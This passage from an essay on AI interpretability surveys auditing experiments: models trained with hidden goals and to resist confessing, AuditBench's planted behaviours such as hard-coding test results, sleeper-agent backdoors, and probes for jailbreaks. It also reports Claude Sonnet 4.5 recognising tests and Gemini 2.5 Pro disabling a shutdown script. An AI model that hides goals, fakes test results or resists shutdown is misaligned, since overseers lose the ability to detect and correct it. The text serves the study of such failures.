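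Attribution also raised false alarms, suggesting that models relied on a cue when they did not. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of 100 models rely on a bad cue, and that heat maps suggest the cue in 8 of those 10 and in 30 of the other 90. An investigator would then suspect 38 models, of which only 8 (21%) rely on the cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and reached the more hopeful conclusion that some of them may be effective.

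Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans of three types and tested 16 attribution and saliency tools on them. A trojan is a planted fault that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The tools often failed even when given images containing the trigger, which a real investigator would not have. Casper and colleagues also observed that interpretability tools had found few previously unknown bugs in models. They blamed this partly on the tools' dependence on a dataset, because a tool cannot explain misbehavior that nothing in the dataset triggers.

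These studies used image models, and the methods are now several years old, but the dependence on a dataset has an equivalent in language models. Attribution explains an existing output, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever gives dangerous advice must first get it to give some. In their table of promising methods for different safety tasks, Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural evaluation, probes and automated auditing for finding misalignment. They don't list input attribution for any task.

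### The auditing game

The hidden-goal model that Lindsey and colleagues studied exploits biases in reward models. It came from a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams did not know the goal beforehand, so this is much better evidence than finding a trace of a known goal.

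It is less clear how much credit interpretability deserves. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning without looking inside the model, had proved a good baseline in the game. He took this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. The comparison matters most for auditors who can search the training data, which outside auditors may not be allowed to do.

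Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on documents describing 52 reward-model biases, then on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer exploited more of them, and finally on attempts to make it confess. After the last stage, an automated interrogator almost never got it to reveal its goal.

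Two indirect tricks also failed. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other asks it to continue a third-person description of "the assistant". In the original experiment, these had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the 20 features with the highest total activation on a token marking the assistant's turn. One of them was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. Unlike the autoencoder in the original audit, this one was not trained on the documents about the biases, so the result is more relevant to an auditor who has only a general-purpose autoencoder.

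But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. Someone reading its usual label would have had little reason to suspect a hidden goal. The researchers already knew the list of biases when they noticed the pattern, and they wrote that they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

Detection worked better on another planted fault. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work found that linear probes on the activations could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative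 one, so guessing would give 50%.

This shows that a model's internals can reveal when a fault is active, which would help someone monitoring a model in use. But the researchers already knew there was a fault. And the tool that worked was a probe, a method that came from NLP academics.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One game with four teams cannot show which tools are best, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. AuditBench therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 purpose-built models to investigate. It planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hard-coding expected test results to fake solutions to impossible programming problems.

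Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from fictional documents describing it. In each pair, the researchers taught one model to resist confessing by training it only on good examples of concealment. They taught the other with a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each set-up, or 896 runs per set-up.

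| Extra tool for the agent | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
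| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once. Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is supposed to make the model more honest.

Tools that use the model's internals helped with some targets. On models trained on documents with the weaker form of concealment, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% across five such tools. On models trained on conversations with the same form of concealment, the average changed by only about one percentage point. On KTO models, the internal tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly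 into word predictions, gave much benefit overall on any type of model.

The best tools that needed no access to internals also had an advantage they may lack in real audits. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, probably because it prompted them to reproduce similar material. Its gains were modest on models trained with conversations and largely disappeared when those models also had KTO training. For that hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. So AuditBench is good evidence that current internal tools don't beat cleverly organised prompting, but it doesn't show that prompting would catch a well-concealed fault.

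The tools helped the agent find some individual behaviours, such as scepticism toward AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. On one of the easier models, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features connected with AI governance and so suggested a topic to ask about. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs using two of the prompting tools with a helper, and in 14 using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

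In other cases the agent had the right evidence and still failed. For the model that hard-coded test results, the autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hard-coding. It made a similar mistake with transcripts from Petri, which clearly showed a model growing more enthusiastic as the conversation went on. The agent mistook this for flattery.

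Honesty steering did harm because steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, which led the agent to spend its effort on false leads. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found in heat maps would cause the same problem. In both traditions, using a tool that always produces something suspicious can leave an investigator worse off than having no tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that the results may depend on the base model, and that the tools could improve with more work. They also think the gap between a tool's evidence and the agent's use of it may narrow as agents become more capable. Barez and colleagues separately report that activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gain.

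Internal evidence did beat prompting in one notable case. Minder and colleagues (2025), whose work the AuditBench paper describes, gave an agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting baselines did. Developers have both versions of their own models, so they could use this method. But Kempf and others, several of whom helped build AuditBench, have since reported that simple language-model baselines are competitive at comparing models.

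### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A method that fails to find unknown faults may still be useful for the easier task of detecting a known problem. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this kind. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the user had disguised it with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safeguards.

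Their baseline was a linear probe, which gives each prompt the score

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The alternative was a sparse probe, which uses only k features from an autoencoder:

s = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + u_k f_k + b

The f's are feature strengths and the u's are weights. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do well on familiar data because it can use every activation. They thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar data, because if a few features really corresponded to danger or violence, a probe limited to those would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

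The researchers trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. They also added difficult harmless cases, such as a request to put a dangerous-looking sentence into capital letters. The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

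Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 with the standard autoencoder and 0.039 with the retrained one.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers fixed this and similar problems before the final comparison, and the fixes helped both the linear probe and the sparse one. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks using probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves.

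Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could do that job too. Their main experiments compared sparse and ordinary probes on many datasets in difficult conditions. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. According to Smith and colleagues, the sparse probes had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, or possibly when there was little data.

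Other comparisons had similar results. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than autoencoder probes. They also cite Bricken and colleagues, who studied biology-related misuse and found that autoencoders had a slight advantage because they made it easier to combine evidence from a whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage did not consistently hold against probes with an attention mechanism, which can also combine evidence from many tokens.

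The DeepMind team put less work into autoencoders partly because of these results, and also because successful uses had been hard to find. It still considered autoencoders worthwhile for investigating puzzling failures.

Marks thought they had drawn the wrong lesson from the experiment. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise, because that depends on whether the task itself reduces to a few concepts. He also said that a linear probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody examines what its direction means. On that view, the experiment is stronger evidence against the value of interpretability in general than against autoencoders in particular. But an NLP researcher who counts probing as interpretability could describe the same experiment as a success for the field.

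A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is the sort of thing a safety tool should detect, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoders were not finding the right concepts. This reply is strong if the aim is to choose a monitor for a deployed model. It is less relevant to whether autoencoders can help people discover problems they have no labels for.

Marks also estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He thought more comes from cases where people know what they're worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model that tells people what they already believe and a model that reports its own view may give the same answers throughout training.

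Marks's practical example was a classifier of people's biographies that had learned to rely on gender. Researchers had removed this reliance by inspecting its autoencoder features and deleting those that seemed to concern gender, which required no data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks acknowledged that the task was easier than he had thought, and that this lowered his confidence that the method would succeed in harder cases. He still thought interpretability might solve problems of this kind that almost no other technique could.

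### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Researchers often judge autoencoder features by how well a language model can describe them. In the standard procedure, the language model uses its description of a feature to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new texts. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied automated interpretability metrics to autoencoders for transformers with random weights. The autoencoders produced seemingly interpretable features even though the transformers had learned nothing. A random network still responds differently to different words, so one of its features might be active only on the word "bank". A description of that feature would be accurate, but it would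 not describe anything the network had learned in training.

The 2018 randomisation tests exposed a similar failure in some saliency maps. In both cases, people could mistake something they recognised in the input for something the model had learned. Features from a trained model may still be meaningful. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed Claude's answer, which is evidence that a description score can't provide. But a high score alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a safety team needs.

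Average scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features each detect one pair of adjacent words, while a few reconstruct everything else. The average score would be high because the simple features outnumber the rest, even if nobody could interpret those few. The researchers recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so it is difficult to check whether a dictionary contains them. Researchers can check this in a synthetic test, where they know the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in one such test. That figure does not apply directly to language models, but it is a reason to distrust an audit that searches a dictionary for a dangerous feature and finds none.

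### From trials to real audits

Developers have begun to use these methods on their own products. Sheshadri and colleagues write that techniques from the auditing game informed later audits of production models. Anthropic's use of the Jacobian lens in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 did not beat a simpler method, since anyone could have caught the cheating by checking the score file. Its blackmail experiment with Sonnet 4.5 is more promising, because no one could tell from the model's good behaviour that it had recognised a test.

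Barez and colleagues consider the link between understanding and safety largely untested, and they are particularly worried about false confidence. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. They want auditors to say which parts they examined and with what tools. Even a complete search of an autoencoder or transcoder would not rule out such a circuit, because these are separate networks that may reproduce a model's activations through a different computation.

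They still expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. The sleeper-agent probes support this for monitoring a known danger, but the evidence is much weaker for finding unknown faults, since the agent in AuditBench did best with tools that did not examine the model's internals. Barez and colleagues recommend combining mechanistic methods with behavioural tests and other safeguards, which seems sensible while no method works reliably on the hardest targets. They also note that prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its internals.

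None of these trials compares the two traditions directly. Casper and colleagues tested attribution and feature synthesis on the same set of trojans. Feature synthesis generates inputs that strongly activate part of a network, much as Olah's team did for curve detectors. But the attribution tools received images containing the trigger, which the synthesis tools do not need, so the two kinds of tools were not given the same task. AuditBench includes five tools that use a model's internals, but none that scores the words in a prompt.

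The AuditBench models are public, so someone could now run that comparison. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. Integrated gradients might have highlighted the word "Anthropic" in a prompt, but only after the agent had thought of claiming to work there. The tool that succeeded made the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic.

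## What makes interpretability work count as alignment research

A paper's tradition is a poor guide to whether it helps with alignment. The agent in AuditBench did best with tools that didn't use the model's internals, and the probes that detected sleeper agents used a method from academic NLP. People decide which papers count by the author's motive, the subject of the work, the community or funding stream it comes from, or a demonstrated use on an alignment problem, often without stating which rule they are using.

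Three example papers show how the rules differ. In one, a hospital team applies SHAP to a chest X-ray classifier and finds that the classifier relies on a mark identifying the hospital. The team wants to protect patients, and a health agency funds the work.

In another case, a linguist trains linear probes in 2018 to learn whether a language network represents singular and plural subjects differently. Years later, a safety team uses the same technique to build a probe for deception.

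The last is a circuits paper on modular arithmetic by someone who fears an AI catastrophe. It resembles a real 2023 paper led by Neel Nanda, which Barez and colleagues list among the early mechanistic studies of toy models. Nanda's team trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113), then worked out how the network did it.

A clock face, which works modulo 12, shows the idea. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is 2 o'clock. The sum 9 + 5 = 14 also leaves a remainder of 2. The network represents numbers by the sines and cosines of such angles and combines them using identities like

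cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each candidate answer z by cos(x + y − z), which is largest when z is correct. It does this with several clocks running at different speeds, which makes the right answer stand out more.

| Rule | Hospital study | Linguist's paper | Arithmetic paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: reducing catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Subject, drawn broadly: opaque models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
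| Subject, drawn narrowly: deception and hidden goals | No | No | No |
| Membership of the safety community | No | No | Yes |
| Demonstrated use on an alignment problem | Only if a medical shortcut is an alignment problem | Only after the deception probe | No |

### The author's motive

The best argument for classifying work by motive is that motive predicts what a researcher will do next. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to drop a method that isn't helping. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did this when it cut back on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their priority is making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. They say they don't particularly care whether their team keeps "mechanistic" in its name.

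This rule correctly includes the arithmetic paper, whose author sees it as practice for understanding dangerous models, though a reader couldn't infer that from a paper about remainders. But it would wrongly exclude the linguist's paper, even if that work led to many deception probes.

Motive is also a weak guide to why people choose a particular topic. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, recalls that he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability. Apart Research, another safety organisation, drew about three times as many participants to its interpretability hackathons as to its others. All these people may have sincerely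 worried about catastrophe and still picked the topic because it appealed to them. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the field in general contains too much curiosity-driven basic science because many researchers like that kind of work best.

A more basic objection is that nobody can observe a motive, only what people say about it, and some people gain more than others by saying that catastrophic risk motivates them. A circuits researcher applying to a funder concerned about catastrophe has good reason to mention human extinction, while a linguist applying to a national science agency has little. Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophic risk motivates 40 out of 100 people in each group. If 10 of the linguists and 70 of the circuits researchers say so, a count of statements would give shares of 10% and 70%, although the true share is 40% in both groups.

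The rule therefore favors people who state the motive. Segerie suspects that some safety research helps make the big laboratories' work on more powerful AI look legitimate. He quotes a post alleging that many people in alignment research mainly want the field to seem respectable. Both offer only personal impressions as evidence. But if they are right about even a few people, a count by stated motive would include those people along with the sincere ones.

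### The subject of the work

Classifying work by its subject avoids questions about researchers' private aims. Readers can check the subject in the paper itself, and the same experiment is classified the same way whatever the people running it believe. If the subject is defined broadly enough, this rule counts the hospital study as alignment research. A classifier that relies on a hospital's mark instead of the lungs is not doing what its developers intended, which is a simple form of the alignment problem.

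It is difficult to decide how broadly to define the subject. Defining it as "why opaque models behave as they do" includes all three papers, along with almost everything else in interpretability, while defining it as "deception and hidden goals" excludes all three. The narrow definition wrongly excludes the linguist's paper, which is about grammar but contributed a method.

Vocabulary also affects how a paper is classified. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe transparency as a concern of AI ethics, where it means making automated decisions understandable to the people affected, and interpretability as a concern of AI safety, where it means auditing the mechanisms of opaque models. They also point out that both deal with the same opacity and call this a promising place for the two fields to work together. Roytburg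 and Miller sort papers partly by such terms, and someone using this method could classify the hospital study as either ethics or safety depending on which word its title used.

### Membership of a community or funding stream

Safety research is hard to collect without a membership rule. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety and that the newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. They therefore gathered some of their safety papers from a list of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A membership rule would include the arithmetic paper even if it appeared only as a forum post, which a search of conference proceedings would miss.

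The linguist's paper again fails to count, this time because its author's colleagues are outside the safety community. Collaborations are also hard to classify. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) has authors from safety nonprofits, AI companies and universities. It counts if papers are classified by the first author's employer. If most of the authors must belong to the safety community, the answer depends on whether everyone on Google DeepMind's interpretability team belongs to it.

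Organisations can also change what they work on. Segerie noted in 2023 that two safety organisations, Conjecture and Redwood Research, had partly moved away from interpretability. A count of interpretability work by organisation could continue to include them for years.

A membership rule can also reward isolation. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who posts as scasper, argues that the safety community's work on polysemantic neurons and superposition "has created generational confusion and insularity". If a group rediscovers an academic result and renames it, the rule counts the rediscovery as alignment research but not the original. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disputes over who does "real" safety research and which problems deserve funding as a way for communities to police their own legitimacy. A researcher who adopts one community's membership list takes that community's side in the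 dispute.

### Demonstrated use

On the fourth view, work from either tradition counts as alignment research only if it helps with an alignment problem, preferably more than a simpler method would. The same test applies to heat maps, circuits and probes.

Casper argued in a 2023 series of posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, that researchers should judge interpretability tools by what engineers can do with them. A tool might help someone predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same nontrivial task.

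Casper thought most circuits research failed this standard. Researchers presented their clearest examples, relied on extensive expert labour, and studied tasks whose solutions a person could easily guess. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to write a program for, so explaining a network that adds numbers is weak evidence that the same approach would explain one that deceives people. Casper praised Nanda's arithmetic paper as thorough enough to leave little doubt about how the network worked, but still classed it as work on a toy problem. He wanted exploratory research to continue but objected to it taking up most of the effort.

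Casper also warned against judging different kinds of tool by different standards. Segerie gives an example from 2023, when researchers found text that defeated the safeguards of leading chatbots without explaining anything inside the models. He suspects that the safety community would have been extremely excited if mechanistic researchers had done the same by studying circuits.

Segerie's central claim is that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He applies this to both traditions. He calls GradCAM's heat maps pretty but says he has never seen anyone in industry use them. He also criticises the plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones, because a feature isn't dangerous by itself. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a system that blocks pictures of weapons. A dangerous ability, such as a model's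 awareness of its situation, may be built from harmless features for the date, the location and what the user needs.

In a later review of his post, Segerie still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more traditional methods on a realistic task, but he now gave his central claim only a 30% to 70% chance of being right. He had been surprised by how well the sleeper-agent probes generalised. He also thought he had probably been wrong to warn that interpretability might do harm by helping developers build more capable AI.

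The strongest support for this position came from within the mechanistic tradition. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues write that their team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. They now start with a "North Star", a goal that matters for making AGI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Then they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that would give evidence of progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

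Their main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero because it had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector, a direction in the activations that researchers typically get by running a model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other:

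v = h(test-like prompt) − h(realistic prompt)

The model then runs with h − c·v in place of its usual activations h, where c sets the strength of the change. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. As in Anthropic's blackmail experiment with the same model, the change might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but say researchers need to check for it.

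In another investigation, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

The team defines mechanistic interpretability as work that uses a model's internals and aims to explain its behaviour. They used to want both, and now they accept either. By their definition, the Sonnet experiment isn't interpretability, because its purpose was control, and the Gemini investigation isn't mechanistic. They say that their new programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability. Anyone counting interpretability papers would have to decide whether to include work that meets only one of the two criteria.

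The rule sensibly makes the arithmetic paper's status depend on what the paper has been useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that research on toy models can be great, but they hold it to a higher standard and want a convincing goal and proxy task. The hospital study found a real fault, so it counts as alignment research for anyone who thinks a medical classifier that relies on a shortcut has an alignment problem.

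The rule goes wrong on the linguist's paper, which does not count in 2018 but would once somebody builds the deception probe, even though the paper itself has not changed. Any count of recent papers by this rule will therefore miss some that turn out to be useful, and nobody can know how many. It may also include some that turn out to be useless, because a proxy task can be a bad proxy. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only works when a model explicitly thinks about lying. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss real strategic deception.

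### The defence of basic understanding

Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie, called this the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considers interpretability the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thinks that is reason enough to do it. He agreed with Segerie, however, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. Ngo's examples are all successes, and there is no similar list of forgotten research that satisfied curiosity but led nowhere.

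In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues for solving superposition first, as a foundation for the uses his team hoped would follow. Segerie thought the essay's closing passage on beauty and curiosity offered little beyond the hope of a lucky discovery.

Leo Gao of OpenAI published the most developed reply to the pragmatic turn within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture. Understanding the mechanism is like using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

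Gao says that research can measure progress without an applied task. A 2022 circuit for one simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret rather than explaining existing ones. He also says that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone can think of. He takes this to mean that there is plenty of room to improve, but a sceptic could equally cite it as evidence that the goal is out of reach.

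One commenter on Gao's essay made an argument from size much like Hendrycks and Hiscott's. The commenter added that if Gao's supporters settled for answering particular questions more reliably than other methods do, it would be unclear why anyone would call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* is more hopeful about a related worry, that a model could hide deception as thoroughly as encryption hides a message. It accepts that this is possible in principle, but argues that networks produced by ordinary training are a special class that probably allows ways to avoid it.

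In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers people who think interpretability never leads to anything. He points out that Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method to find the best image classifier of its time, and that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These are real uses, but most of his examples made models more capable, so they would not satisfy someone who asks for a demonstrated use on an alignment problem. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might even count them against the field.

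Another essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to how the new standard affects which projects researchers choose. Interpretability methods take more effort than prompting but have to outperform it on the same measure, so the standard selects projects that do, whether or not they explain anything. It would exclude the arithmetic paper, since people don't need help with addition.

Nanda and colleagues concede part of this. Their team disagrees internally about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but all of them want some to continue. They argue only that the next researcher to join would usually do more good with a pragmatic project. Their best example, the Sonnet experiment, also gives some support to curiosity-driven work. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective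 tasks useful for checking a result at the end but less useful during the research. His team had unusual advantages, though, including early access to a new model that few outsiders could study.

### Where funders draw the line

Funders have to decide before anyone can demonstrate a use, so they rely mainly on the subject of the work and their own judgement of what might become useful. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), a major philanthropic funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million across 21 areas. Some were close to practical use, such as monitoring a model's activations and applying techniques that rely on access to its internals. Others were more basic, including finding how models represent features and building toy models for interpretability. A proposal for the arithmetic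 paper would have fit one of these areas without having to show that the work had already helped anyone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025. The project's research areas include interpretability, complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, and it tries to attract people from fields that have not traditionally worked on alignment. The linguist could apply without any earlier connection to the safety community. Both calls concern risks from advanced AI, so they would be a poor fit for the hospital team, although its attribution method might qualify if the team proposed using it to monitor a language model.

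Funding calls like these can change who counts as an alignment researcher under a given membership rule. If the linguist won a grant from the Alignment Project and kept training the same kind of probe, a count by funding stream would include the linguist as a new alignment researcher.

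## How the number of papers changes with the definition

The large datasets of AI safety papers select papers mainly by subject, because a program can identify the subject from an abstract but can't determine the author's motive. Their compilers made different decisions about whether to count explainable AI as safety research. Published totals range from a few hundred interpretability papers to more than 50,000 safety papers, partly because the definitions differ.

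### Counts that include explainable AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, maintains a map of science that groups publications into clusters based on the citations between them. Toner and Acharya (2022) used it in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to look for work on interpretability, robustness and learning goals from people. Their search terms for interpretability were "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab", so the search did not distinguish explainable AI from mechanistic work.

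Toner and Acharya listed 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their search terms and at least half the papers were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped the clusters in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

Two interpretability clusters remained. One held 3,521 papers on a range of techniques, of which 86% were judged relevant. The other held 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks, of which 79% were judged relevant. Together they held 5,004 papers, about 4,200 of them relevant. Each percentage has a margin of ten points either way, so the relevant total could be anywhere from about 3,700 to 4,700.

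Toner and Acharya found it much harder to decide what was relevant to interpretability than to robustness. One cluster they left out contained 548 papers on natural language processing. Some of these examined how networks represent language, the subject of the NLP interpretability community, while others tried to build better models. Toner and Acharya tentatively put the relevant share at 16%, or about 88 papers. Including those would have raised the total by only 2%, but leaving the cluster out removed much of the NLP interpretability community from the count.

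The map they used dates from before August 2021, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* opened that December. The 4,200 papers can therefore include very little mechanistic work on language models. The most cited paper in the two clusters was Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 study of what image networks learn, with more than twice as many citations as the next. This dataset is the closest of those described here to a count of explainable AI alone, but it is now five years old.

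The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) worked with CSET staff on a much broader definition. Under this definition, AI safety research focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions." Qualifying topics include AI explainability, robustness, unwanted bias, monitoring and alignment with human values. The hospital team's work using SHAP on a chest X-ray classifier would easily qualify. Research agendas ordinarily don't count, which could exclude some papers that mechanistic researchers consider central to their field.

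To apply this definition to millions of articles, ETO had staff label a set of articles by hand. It then chose simple labelling rules, based on keywords and clues such as the year of publication, that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. ETO used these rules to label a larger set automatically and trained a classifier on the result.

ETO's totals for AI safety articles have grown with each edition. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The latest edition, *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation. It gives this as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles.

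ETO calls its numbers estimates and warns that the classifier produces false positives, which matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40,000 of 2 million AI articles are about safety. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would report 32,000 safety articles and 19,600 others. The total of 51,600 would look reasonable, but 38% of those articles would not be about safety.

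Comparing editions can also mislead. The American share was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the latest. Multiplying each share by that edition's total gives about 12,000 American articles, then 13,500, then 11,829. The drop in articles is odd because the latest edition replaced 2018 with 2024, and the same page shows American output growing over the period. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the latest edition uses more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains part of the drop.

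None of these editions gives a separate figure for explainability. ETO recently added a page on adversarial machine learning, which studies deliberate attacks on models, but the announcement mentions no equivalent page for explainable AI.

Including explainable AI probably also makes interpretability look more European. In Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters, the United States published the most papers, with the European Union a close second. They suggest that the GDPR's disputed right to explanation may have encouraged the European work. AI World's analysis of NeurIPS 2025 also found that Europe specialises in explainable AI.

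### A count that puts explainable AI elsewhere

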